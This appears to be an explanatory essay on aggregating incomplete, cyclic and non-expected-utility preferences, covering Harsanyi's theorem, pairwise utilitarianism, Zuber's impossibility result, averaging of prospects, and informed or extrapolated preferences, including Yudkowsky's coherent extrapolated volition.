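The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and society's are preorders that satisfy independence. It also assumes strong Pareto and a condition about incomparable options, which implies that if one person cannot compare two options and everyone else is indifferent, society does not rank the two options. (Strong Pareto alone would let society rank them either way.) For a finite population, we can represent each person's preferences by a list of numbers, or something slightly more general, so that the sum of the lists represents society's preferences. For an infinite population, an ordinary sum may not exist, but a more general linear operation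 can replace it. Harsanyi's additive formula therefore does not require completeness or continuity if utilities can be something other than single numbers.

However, society's preferences may have the same priorities as people's preferences, as well as the same gaps. Suppose that a million people share the preferences in the example, and society adds their lists entry by entry. A policy would give each of them $1,000 but reduce one person's fame by a thousandth of a unit. The total change is negative in the first two entries and positive only in the third, so society rejects the policy. If this seems absurd, the problem is probably the assumption that anyone cares about fame in this way, since adding the lists only applies each person's priorities to the group.

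### A cycle that everyone shares

Cyclic preferences are a more serious problem for aggregation than incomplete ones. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Weak Pareto requires society to strictly prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, so society must also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These social preferences can't form an ordering, because an ordering that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

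This argument doesn't involve lotteries or comparisons between people. In response, a utilitarian must restrict the domain (the kinds of individual preferences that the method accepts), give up weak Pareto, or give up the social ordering. Everyone is unlikely to share a cycle, but under strong Pareto one person's cycle is enough if nobody else cares about the options, as the case of the ornament boxes showed.

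Restricting the domain means excluding people with cyclic preferences or correcting their preferences first. Giving up weak Pareto means departing from at least one preference that everybody has, and the cycle gives no basis for choosing which. A planner could avoid choosing arbitrarily by treating A, B and C as equally good, but she would then depart from all three preferences.

The planner could also leave all three options unranked. This satisfies a weaker principle that Kurata and Nakamura call Non-Reversal, under which society must not rank B at least as high as A if everyone prefers A to B. They study it for people whose preferences have gaps, but it also allows a consistent, though empty, social ranking of the three options when everyone shares the same cycle. The planner may then pick any of the three, but everyone would prefer one of the others to the one she picks.

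### Utilities for pairs of options

The third way out is to let society's preferences form cycles too. In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a theory of utility that can represent them. It assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries instead of a number to each lottery. This number is positive if the person prefers p to q, negative if she prefers q to p, and zero if she is indifferent. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). The value for two lotteries is an average over the pairs of outcomes they could produce if drawn independently:

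φ(p, q) = Σ p(a)·q(b)·φ(a, b),

where the sum covers every outcome a of p and every outcome b of q. Fishburn's name for this is skew-symmetric bilinear utility, or SSB utility.

If someone satisfies the vNM axioms, their SSB utility has the form φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), where u(p) is the expected utility of p. These differences add up to zero around any loop, so they cannot represent cyclic preferences. Other SSB utilities can represent them, for example one with φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1.

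A person with these SSB utilities always prefers one of the three options to whichever she has. But she prefers none of them to a lottery that gives each an equal chance. Compared with A, the lottery has a one-third chance of C, which she likes more, and a one-third chance of B, which she likes less, so she is indifferent between the lottery and A. Hugo Sonnenschein proved a more general result in 1971. If a person's preferences are continuous and convex, then any closed and bounded set that contains all mixtures of its members has an option to which she prefers nothing else in the set. Convexity implies that someone who prefers both p and q to r also prefers any mixture of p and q to r. The proof does not assume transitivity.

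Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, use this fact to answer the money pump. Someone who can choose her favourite mixture at the start has no reason to exchange it later for anything the dealer offers. This reply works if the mixture is a lasting division, such as a budget split between three projects. It is less convincing for a lottery, because once the lottery has produced A, she prefers C and the dealer can start again.

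### Adding majority margins

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method for turning people's orderings of three or more options into a social ordering must either make one person a dictator or violate at least one of two plausible conditions. The first condition is a Pareto principle. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of some options to depend only on how people rank those options. (The rule with the same name in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment concerned one person's choices.) Economists later required less than a social ordering, but as long as they still ruled out social cycles, most of the methods they found gave some people a weaker kind of dictatorial power or had other serious faults.

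Brandl and Brandt allow social cycles, but require society and each individual to have SSB preferences over all lotteries. They assume strong Pareto, anonymity, and a version of Arrow's independence condition that applies to sets such as all the lotteries over A and B. They also assume at least five outcomes and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences. Only one method, which they call pairwise utilitarianism, satisfies these conditions. For each pair of outcomes, society's SSB utility is the majority margin, which is the number of people who prefer the first outcome minus the number who prefer the second.

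The theorem also restricts individuals' preferences over lotteries. On a common scale, φ(a, b) must be 1, 0 or −1 for every person and every pair of outcomes. Each person therefore prefers whichever lottery is more likely, if the two are drawn independently, to give her the outcome she likes better. Her preferences between outcomes need not be transitive, so the theorem still allows people whose own preferences cycle over A, B and C.

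It also holds if everyone has an ordering of the outcomes, but even then people will have cycles over lotteries. Brandl and Brandt's example is a person who ranks A over B over C over D and compares three lotteries:

- p gives C for certain.
- q gives A with probability 2/5 and D with probability 3/5.
- r gives B with probability 3/5 and D with probability 2/5.

She prefers p to q because q gives D 60% of the time and she prefers C to D. She prefers q to r because q has the better outcome 40% of the time and r only 36% (3/5 × 3/5). She prefers r to p because r gives B 60% of the time and she prefers B to C. Under these conditions, everyone who strictly ranks four or more outcomes must have cyclic preferences, whereas the original problem was only that some people happen to have them. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna in support of such preferences, but the theorem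 describes how people rank social policies only if these preferences extend well beyond the gambles in an experiment.

### A majority that cycles

A small example shows how the method treats a person with a cycle. Person 1 prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Person 2 ranks A over B over C, and person 3 ranks B over C over A. Adding their SSB utilities gives the majority margins:

| Comparison | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Margin |
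|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Society prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it has no best outcome among the three. The best mixture is 3/5 A, 1/5 B and 1/5 C. To check this, we can compare it with each outcome in turn:

- Against A: 1/5·(−1) + 1/5·1 = 0.
- Against B: 3/5·1 + 1/5·(−3) = 0.
- Against C: 3/5·(−1) + 1/5·3 = 0.

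Society does not prefer any of the three outcomes to the mixture, so it does not prefer any other mixture of them to this one either. With only three outcomes, other methods could also meet Brandl and Brandt's conditions, so this example illustrates their method but does not show that it is unique.

All three people prefer B to C, yet the mixture gives C a one-in-five chance. Persons 2 and 3 would like to transfer that chance to B. Person 1 would not, because A is the most likely outcome of the mixture, and she prefers C to A but A to B. Because of her cycle, Strong Pareto does not require the transfer. This could not happen if all three had orderings, because B would then do at least as well as C against any other outcome for each of them.

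A planner who wanted a ranking could instead add up each outcome's margins. A wins by 1 and loses by 1, for a score of 0. B loses by 1 and wins by 3, for a score of 2. C loses by 3 and wins by 1, for a score of −2. These net pairwise wins rank B over A over C, so the planner would choose B. If everyone has an ordering, this method is equivalent to the Borda count. The scores always produce an ordering, but they violate Arrow's independence condition. If C became unavailable, A would score 1 and B would score −1, so the planner would switch from B to A even though nobody's preference between them had changed.

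Whether the mixture is a better answer depends partly on what it means in practice. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates with four budget proposals. A majority of 70 to 30 prefers A to B, while majorities of 55 to 45 prefer B to C and C to A. The best mixture, 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C, is itself a budget, with 25% for education, 26.7% for transport, 30% for health and 18.3% for the military, so nobody has to choose at random. But if A, B and C are three places to build one airport, society must eventually pick one, and a majority will then prefer another.

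### The strength of preferences

Pairwise utilitarianism counts how many people prefer one outcome to another but doesn't measure how strongly. The theorem requires a person to be indifferent between a certain mild headache and an even chance of perfect health or death, because each option has the better outcome half the time. If 51 people would avoid a headache under one policy while 49 would avoid death under another, society prefers the first policy by a margin of 2. Brandl and Brandt concede that their method is no more utilitarian than Borda's rule.

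Arrow's independence condition explains this loss. Brandl and Brandt give a case with two people who satisfy the vNM axioms, each with utilities scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The first gives A utility 1 and both B and C utility 0. The second gives A utility 1/3, B utility 1 and C utility 0. A has a total of 4/3 and B has a total of 1, so A wins. If the first person's utility for B rises to 1/2, B's total becomes 3/2 and B wins. Yet both people still rank all lotteries over A and B as before, the first by the chance of A and the second by the chance of B. What changed is how the first person compares B with lotteries over A and C, which the independence condition treats as irrelevant.

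A utilitarian has good reason to reject the condition in this form. How a person compares A and B with a third outcome is evidence of how much she would gain from having A instead of B, which a utilitarian wants to know. The condition is also restrictive even without cycles. Brandl and Brandt show that if society and all its members must satisfy the vNM axioms, anonymous aggregation is possible only when each person divides the outcomes into at most two classes, such as good and bad. With at least four outcomes, the only such method is approval voting.

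Without the independence condition, a utilitarian could add SSB utilities of any size. If each of person 3's preferences in the example were five times as strong, society would prefer B to A by 3 (5 − 1 − 1), B to C by 7 and C to A by 5. The social cycle would disappear and B would be best, although person 1 would still have her cycle. The choice of units matters as much as it did for vNM utilities.

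Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, however, does not extend to SSB preferences. According to Brandl and Brandt, Fishburn and Gehrlein (1987) found in *Aggregation theory for SSB utility functionals* that when people and society have such preferences, Pareto indifference no longer implies that society's utilities are a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Stronger Pareto principles do not imply it either.

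Pareto indifference can fail to produce a sum. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B, and C, and one person cares only about avoiding C while another cares only about avoiding A. Both are indifferent between two lotteries only if the lotteries have the same chance of C and the same chance of A, which makes them the same lottery. Pareto indifference therefore places no constraint on society, which could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But both people satisfy the vNM axioms, so any weighted sum of their utilities represents an ordering and cannot produce that cycle. Brandl and Brandt recover the sum only by adding Arrow's independence condition, which rules out considering how strong people's preferences are. A utilitarian who wants to include people with cyclic preferences and also consider how much they care needs another argument for adding.

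## Aggregating preferences that violate expected utility

Someone who makes the Allais choices may still rank all lotteries without gaps or cycles. If her ranking is continuous, it can be represented by assigning a number to each lottery, although these numbers are not expected utilities. Her preferences therefore look easier to aggregate than those of someone who cannot compare an egg with an album.

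Suppose a town must choose between policies that pay every resident the same amount, and all the residents make the Allais choices. Weak Pareto requires society to share their preferences, so society violates independence too. This is less serious than a shared cycle, because society can still have an ordering. If the residents agree about all lotteries that pay everyone the same amount, society can adopt their ordering of them. But Harsanyi's second premise, that social preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, is then false.

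A planner could respond by dropping independence for society as well and requiring only dominance. Dominance requires society to prefer one policy to another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some cases. Even dominance can conflict with the Pareto principle.

### Pareto against dominance

The main results concern uncertainty rather than risk. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with betting on a horse race (uncertainty) and playing roulette (risk). Under subjective expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person acts as if she assigned a probability to each possible state of the world and maximised expected utility. The counterpart of independence in this theory is the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between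 them.

Suppose two farmers, Esther and Frank, have no idea how likely a wet summer is. A water project would give Esther a utility of 1 in a wet summer and 0 in a dry one, and would do the reverse for Frank. Both are cautious and give the worse state a weight of 3/4 and the better one a weight of 1/4, so each values the project at 0.25. No fixed probability of a wet summer fits this rule, because which state gets the larger weight depends on the option. The alternative guarantees each of them 0.4. Both prefer the guarantee, so by the Pareto principle society should too. But if society adds their utilities with equal weights, the project is worth 1 in either summer and the guarantee only 0.8, so by dominance society should prefer the project.

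Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, proves that this conflict is general. An option in his framework yields a lottery with known probabilities in each state. He assumes that each person's preferences, and society's, meet three conditions:

- They form an ordering and satisfy a continuity axiom.
- They respect dominance. An option is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good in every state, and strictly better if its lottery is also strictly better in some state.
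- They satisfy independence where the probabilities are known.

Zuber also assumes that preferences are diverse enough that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which she has a strict preference and everyone else is indifferent. Two lotteries that differed only in Esther's harvest would meet this condition for her. Given these assumptions, society can satisfy strong Pareto only if everyone maximises subjective expected utility and has the same beliefs about the states. Society must then maximise a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

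The proof treats an option as a table of utilities, with a row for each person and a column for each state.

1. Where the probabilities are known, everybody satisfies the vNM axioms. Harsanyi's theorem therefore applies, and social utility in each state is a weighted sum of the utilities in that column.
2. By strong Pareto, the social value of the whole table depends only on how good each row is for the person concerned. By dominance, it depends only on the column sums.
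3. Working row by row must therefore give the same ranking as working column by column. The diversity assumption lets the entries vary independently, and a known mathematical result then implies that the two methods agree only if each entry makes its own separate contribution to a total.
4. Because the column sums are already weighted sums, an entry's contribution must be the person's utility times her weight times a number for the state. That number is the same in every row, so everyone must weigh the states by the same probabilities.

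The farmers' rows and columns give opposite answers because each farmer evaluates a whole row cautiously, so the value of one entry in Esther's row depends on whether the other is higher or lower. Even people who maximise subjective expected utility can produce the same conflict if their beliefs differ. For example, both farmers might favour the project because each expects the weather that suits them.

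Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato independently reached the same conclusion, also in 2015. As Zuber explains, their framework is more general and covers problems other than uncertainty, but it needs technical assumptions about the set of options that he avoids by placing a lottery in each state. His third condition is also restrictive. The Allais choices violate independence with known probabilities, so his theorem doesn't directly apply to them. It applies to people who are cautious because they don't know the probabilities, such as those who consider several probability distributions and judge an option by the least favourable.

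### Ways out

Zuber discusses three ways to avoid the conflict. One is that the diversity assumption might be false. If everyone had the same preferences over lotteries with known probabilities, society could consistently combine some kinds of non-standard beliefs, but Zuber thinks it restrictive to assume such agreement. The conflict also remains if the diversity assumption holds for only some people.

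Another possibility is to require less of society. Letting society's utility for an outcome depend on the state would accommodate expected-utility maximisers with different beliefs, but not people like the farmers. Dropping dominance altogether would accommodate the farmers. Some economists favour this for the sake of equality. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) describes a view that keeps the Pareto principle and applies inequality aversion to people's expected utilities, so society no longer maximises an expected social utility. A planner who dropped dominance could choose the guaranteed 0.4 for each farmer. But if she still judged results by total utility, she would know in advance that she would regret the choice whatever the weather.

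The remaining way to avoid the contradiction is to weaken the Pareto principle. Requiring only weak Pareto is enough, but it allows society to adopt one person's ordering and ignore everyone else. Other proposals disregard agreement that depends on conflicting beliefs. This does not help with the farmers, who treat the weather in the same way and still agree on the option that is socially worse in both states. Zuber reports that Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon found the same difficulty and responded by applying the Pareto principle only to options about which people have the same tastes. These proposals generally still lead to a weighted sum of utilities, so they do little for someone who also objects that such a sum gives no weight to inequality.

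### Averaging the prospects people face

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) instead gives up the full Pareto principle and obtains a theorem that also covers the Allais choices. The theorem concerns welfare levels and known probabilities. A prospect is a lottery over welfare levels for one person. A single preorder, called the individual preorder, ranks prospects regardless of who faces them, so it compares Esther's prospects with Frank's. A social lottery assigns probabilities to distributions of welfare among a fixed population.

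They make three assumptions about the social preorder:

- Anteriority: if each person faces the same prospect under two social lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone faces the same prospect and is certain to end up at the same level as everyone else, society ranks such lotteries as the individual preorder ranks the prospects.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a social lottery leads to L with probability α and to M otherwise, it makes no difference if people exchange places within L. (The probability α must be a rational number.)

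For any individual preorder, exactly one social preorder satisfies all three. An example with two people shows how the proof works. Suppose a policy gives Esther 4 and Frank 0 for certain.

1. The policy is the same as tossing a coin and giving Esther 4 and Frank 0 either way. By Two-Stage Anonymity, we can exchange their places if the coin lands tails. The result is a coin toss over who gets 4, and it is exactly as good as the original policy.
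2. Each of them now faces an even chance of 4 or 0. They would face the same prospects if one toss gave both of them 4 or both of them 0, so by Anteriority this is equally good too.
3. Their levels are now always equal. By Reduction to Prospects, society ranks this lottery against others of the same type as the individual preorder ranks an even chance of 4 or 0.

For a larger population, the first step mixes all rearrangements of the people in equal proportions, so each person faces the average of everyone's original prospects. One social lottery is therefore at least as good as another if and only if its average prospect is at least as good. A ranking by average prospects also satisfies the three assumptions, because the changes in the first two steps leave the average the same, and when everyone faces the same prospect, that prospect is the average.

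Suppose there is an even chance that Esther gets 4 and Frank 0, and an even chance that both get 2. Esther faces an even chance of 4 or 2, and Frank an even chance of 0 or 2. The average prospect is a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/2 chance of 2 and a 1/4 chance of 0. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being either farmer, faces this prospect.

If the individual preorder follows expected utility, society ranks lotteries by expected total utility. McCarthy and colleagues thus reach Harsanyi's conclusion without assuming that society satisfies completeness, continuity or independence. Society inherits these properties from the individual preorder. But they assume from the start that we can compare one person's prospects with another's, whereas Harsanyi's theorem leaves these comparisons to the choice of weights.

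### Caution that looks like equality

Rank-dependent utility is a widely used theory that permits the Allais choices. Buchak's theory has this form. List the possible welfare levels of a prospect from lowest to highest, w₁ to wₘ, and let qₖ be the probability of getting at least wₖ. The prospect's score is

w₁ + r(q₂)·(w₂ − w₁) + … + r(qₘ)·(wₘ − wₘ₋₁).

The score starts with the worst level, since the person is certain to get at least that much, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r of its probability, where r is a function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the score is expected welfare. If r(x) = x², an improvement with an even chance counts for a quarter of its size, so the person is cautious.

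McCarthy and colleagues use r(x) = x² to compare four prospects, each with four equally likely levels. For [5, 0, 1, 1], the chance of getting at least 1 is 3/4 and the chance of getting 5 is 1/4, so the score is (3/4)²·1 + (1/4)²·4 = 13/16.

| Levels | Score | Total of the four levels |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | 1 | 4 |
| [5, 0, 1, 1] | 13/16 | 7 |
| [1, 1, 0, 0] | 1/4 | 2 |
| [5, 0, 0, 0] | 5/16 | 5 |

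The person prefers [1, 1, 1, 1] to [5, 0, 1, 1], but prefers [5, 0, 0, 0] to [1, 1, 0, 0]. Changing the last two outcomes from 1 to 0 in both options of the first pair gives the second pair, so these preferences have the same structure as the Allais choices.

The four rows can also describe what four people get for certain. The average prospect of a society in which people have 5, 0, 1 and 1 is a 1/4 chance of each of those levels, so the scores are the same. Society therefore prefers everyone to have 1, although 5, 0, 1 and 1 has a higher total. When the last two people have 0 instead, society prefers to give 5 to the first person and nothing to the second, rather than 1 to each. The last two people have the same level under both options in each comparison, yet changing that level from 1 to 0 reverses the ranking of what the first two get. Under a utilitarian sum, that change would not affect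 the ranking.

Egalitarians may recognize this pattern. In the first comparison, perfect equality outweighs a larger total. In the second, both distributions are unequal, so the one with the larger total ranks higher. The social score can be written as a weighted sum in which the worst-off person has a weight of 7/16 and the others, from worse off to better off, have 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Economists have treated such formulas as typical egalitarian rules. A risk function that ignores every improvement short of certainty gives all the weight to the worst off, which is the maximin rule associated with Rawls.

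But the rule places no value on equality itself. Suppose a coin toss gives either both farmers 4 or both 0. Someone who wants people to end up equal would prefer this to a toss that gives one farmer 4 and the other 0. Someone who wants equal chances would prefer that second toss to giving Esther 4 and Frank 0 outright. All three policies have the same average prospect, so society is indifferent between them. The extra weight for the worst off comes entirely from caution about individual risk. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that many judgements that seem egalitarian may have the same source.

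People's actual attitudes to risk could push the ranking the other way. McCarthy and colleagues note that the risk functions with the most empirical support are S-shaped, which can favour those at the very top of a large population. For example, suppose people count a 1% chance of an improvement as if it were 5%, and a 2% chance as if it were 8%. In a population of 100, the best-off person would get a weight of 0.05 and the second best-off only 0.03, so a transfer from the second to the first would count as an improvement. McCarthy and colleagues say this might cast doubt on people's attitudes to risk. It could equally cast doubt on using those attitudes to distribute welfare when nobody faces risk.

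Excluding them also has a drawback. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) concludes that, even for one person's well-being, no criterion can be rational, respect individual preferences and also ignore attitudes to risk in riskless situations.

### What the averaging rule gives up

Suppose both farmers have the risk function r(x) = x². Frank will have 2 whatever happens. Esther can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble scores (1/2)²·10 = 2.5, so she prefers it. If she takes it, the average prospect is a 1/4 chance of 10, a 1/2 chance of 2 and a 1/4 chance of 0. This scores (3/4)²·2 + (1/4)²·8 = 1.625, compared with 2 if she declines. Society therefore prefers that she decline, although she has already allowed for her own caution and nobody else is affected. Even if Frank gained 0.1 from the gamble, so that both strictly preferred it, society would still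 reject it. This happens because Esther's 1/2 chance of 10 becomes a 1/4 chance in the average, and the risk function reduces smaller chances by a larger proportion.

The rule still respects some unanimous preferences. If the risk function always rises with probability and one lottery gives each person a better chance of reaching every welfare level, society prefers that lottery. But the rule can't satisfy the full Pareto principle. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their assumptions and some mild conditions, the principle holds for populations of every size essentially if and only if the individual preorder satisfies independence. They add that critics of non-expected utility may see this result as an objection to it, while its defenders may see evidence of a hidden problem with Pareto.

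Society's preferences also violate dominance. With two people and the same risk function, the worse-off person has a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person 1/4, so the distributions (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) both score 0. But a coin toss between them has an average prospect with four equally likely levels, −2, −1, 3 and 6, which scores −1/4. Giving both people −1/8 for certain scores −1/8, so society prefers it to the coin toss, even though it is worse than either result of the toss. McCarthy and colleagues prove that such violations are hard to avoid. In their version of the theorem for populations that vary in size, if the individual preorder is complete and continuous, society respects a probabilistic form of dominance only if that preorder satisfies independence.

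Their possibility theorem is consistent with Zuber's impossibility theorem because Zuber requires both strong Pareto and dominance, and the averaging rule can violate both when people depart from expected utility. A shared ranking of prospects would not avoid the conflict, since Esther and Frank agree about how good each prospect is but still care about different farms.

The averaging rule also relies on transitivity. The individual preorder may have gaps and may violate continuity and independence, but it cannot contain cycles.

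### People who differ about risk

A single individual preorder leaves out disagreement about risk, which is common. Suppose Esther is cautious and counts a 50% chance of an improvement as 1/4 of that improvement, while Frank is bold and counts it as 3/4. A planner must choose between two policies whose results depend on a coin toss.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Esther's score | Frank's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
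| A | Esther 5, Frank 3 | Esther 1, Frank 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | Esther 2.5, Frank 4.5 | Esther 2.5, Frank 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Both prefer B, which gives the risk to the person who likes it. But if it doesn't matter who has which level, A has the better result however the coin lands. On heads, A gives one person 5 and the other 3, while B gives 4.5 and 2.5. On tails, A gives 3 and 1, while B gives 2.5 and 0.5. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl has argued that different attitudes to risk create this kind of dilemma, in which a planner must choose either an act that everyone likes less or an act that is sure to turn out worse. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes a way out based on the complaints people could make about a choice.

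An alternative is to add people's rank-dependent scores, each calculated with that person's own risk function. The sum favours B by 6 to 5, and it satisfies strong Pareto. But it treats fair lotteries strangely. If both farmers are cautious, giving Esther 4 and Frank 0 has a total of 4, while tossing a coin for the 4 is worth 1 to each of them, for a total of 2. The planner would therefore rather give everything to either farmer than toss a coin. Harsanyi's theorem does not support this sum, because it assumes that both individuals and society satisfy independence.

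The planner could instead choose one attitude to risk for everybody and apply the averaging rule. But if Esther is cautious and Frank is bold, any choice will overrule at least one of them about risks to their own welfare. Mongin and Pivato describe a related difficulty for Harsanyi's impartial observer, which the economist Prasanta Pattanaik noticed in 1968. The observer must have some attitude to risk, and because that attitude is subjective, different observers will rank policies differently. McCarthy and colleagues can give the observer the attitude that everyone shares, but this isn't possible when people's attitudes differ, as Esther's and Frank's do.

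## Informed and extrapolated preferences

Esther and Frank disagree about risk, and a planner who imposes one attitude on both overrules at least one of them. The planner might instead ask whether they would still disagree if they knew more and had thought harder. Several philosophers and economists have proposed counting what people would want under better conditions instead of what they want now. A person's informed preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned soundly. Her extrapolated preferences are those she would reach through a longer process of learning, reflection and change. Most of these proposals were meant to address ignorance and poor judgment, not cyclic or incomplete preferences. But if better conditions also made everyone's preferences coherent, Harsanyi's theorem would apply to them.

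### Correcting beliefs

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour reveals, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state of mind to choose. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her. He can still say that she may want something bad for her, because her manifest preference may conflict with her true one.

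Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A would work best, but Ron believes that B would, so he prefers B. His informed preference is for A. The correction changes Ron's belief about how to recover but not his aim of recovering.

Nobody has all the facts, so an observer can only use the best information she has. Harsanyi accepts that two observers with different medical knowledge may therefore assign Ron different informed preferences. Ron already uses the best information he has, so as he sees it, his informed and actual preferences are the same. A planner who corrects his preferences therefore replaces his beliefs with her own.

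De Vita argues in *Individual preferences and social justice* that this lets in the paternalism Harsanyi wanted to keep out. A policymaker could start with the social ranking she favours and then claim that it matches everyone's "right" preferences. Harsanyi answers by separating what is good for Ron from what anyone may force on him. He would allow coercion only to prevent intolerable damage or serious harm to others, though he sees nothing wrong with refusing to buy an alcoholic another drink. This answer is less reassuring when a planner is dividing a public budget, because much of her job is refusing to pay for what people mistakenly want.

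Harsanyi also excludes some preferences that people would still have if they were fully informed. He discounts compulsions, such as a neurotic's urge to keep washing his hands, and tastes that people only pretend to have. He leaves out sadism, envy, resentment and malice because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. If ten people would each gain 1 from seeing a neighbour humiliated, and the neighbour would lose 6, the total gain of 10 outweighs his loss. If the malicious gains are excluded, only the loss of 6 counts, so humiliating him is worse overall.

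This exclusion is a moral judgement, and it can override a unanimous preference. Imagine a tax that costs each of two rivals 1, while each values the other's loss at 2 out of spite. Each has a net gain of 1, so both prefer the tax, and learning more about it need not change their minds. Once the planner excludes the spite, she counts a loss of 1 for each and rejects the tax. The Pareto principle in Harsanyi's theorem must then apply to the remaining preferences. The planner also has to separate the spiteful part of each person's utility from the rest, which she cannot do from a ranking of lotteries alone.

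### Testing desires

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt applied the test of full information to desires as well as beliefs. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at suitable moments, without anyone praising or criticising the desire.

In *On Preferences and Promises*, Regan (1985) gives the example of an adult who longs for artistic success because, as a child, she misunderstood what would please her parents. Under Brandt's procedure, she would repeatedly picture what they really cared about and what a life in art would be like. The longing would count as rational if it persisted, whatever its origin, and as irrational if it faded.

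Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving might survive this treatment too. Brandt's test would then class the craving as rational, even if the addict judged, after careful thought, that he would be much better off without the drug. Harsanyi accepts the addict's judgement and sees no reason why the addict should not try medication or hypnosis instead. So two procedures that use the same facts can lead to opposite recommendations for the same person.

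Brandt's test also depends on what the treatment includes. Strong enough conditioning might remove almost any desire. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only if repeated self-stimulation would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, answers that this "would" still describes a hypothetical situation, so Brandt's test is not about what is actual. This objection seems too quick, since there can be a definite answer to whether a glass would break if dropped. But the answer depends on how far the glass falls, and Brandt's procedure leaves similar details open. As Velleman (1988) argued, the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they picture them. For example, a smoker may ignore a table of death rates but quit after watching a film about one patient.

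### The informed adviser

A fully informed person may want different things from a less informed one simply because their situations differ. A lost walker needs a map, but a fully informed version of her would have no use for one. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. In the definition Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning.

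Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated or that milk would upset his stomach further. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water or another clear drink. Railton calls such things a person's objective interests, according to *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025). Lonnie can also learn about them by experience, if he feels worse after milk and better after water.

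Railton then uses these interests in his account of morality, on which the right act is the one we would rationally approve of if we had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A utilitarian could add up these interests, but she would need each adviser to say how much better one option is than another, not only which is better.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

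Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes a much longer process. To give a superintelligent AI a goal without making its programmers' moral views permanent, he suggests that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and should act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

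In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Like Ron, he needs only one fact to correct his choice. In another case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would disown the killing, so Yudkowsky excludes it from what Fred wants. Harsanyi would also exclude it, but because it is malicious. If Fred were happy to go on hating Steve, only Harsanyi's reason would still apply.

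Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolated wish can be an unreliable guide:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person. Fred would agree at once about the diamond. Other wishes might require years of education before they seemed obvious, and some would remain incomprehensible to him.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled if he would not want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain if he did not.
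- Spread is unpredictability. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can predict.

All three reduce a wish's influence, and they weaken requests for action more than warnings. If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have. A strong and unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might also cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

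Yudkowsky gives no formulas for these quantities, which he calls ad hoc. He changed his mind about the rules within two days of writing them because he feared they would make it too hard for humanity to agree on better ones.

| Proposal | What stays the same | What changes | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | The person's basic attitudes | Her beliefs, reasoning and state of mind | Her own judgement, without antisocial preferences |
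| Brandt | The way her desires respond to facts | The strength of her desires | Which desires survive |
| Railton | Her actual situation and needs | The knowledge and rationality of her imagined adviser | What the adviser would want her to want |
| Yudkowsky | Everyone's present minds, as a starting point | Knowledge, intelligence, character and shared history | What the extrapolated people agree on |

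### Whether the result is an ordering

Information can remove a cycle that comes from false beliefs. Suppose a patient only wants to recover quickly, and she has three leaflets that each compare two medicines. The first lists a recovery time of five days for A and six for B, the second lists five for B and six for C, and the third lists five for C and six for A. If she relies on the leaflet that covers each pair, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Once she learns each medicine's true recovery time, she can rank all three by that number.

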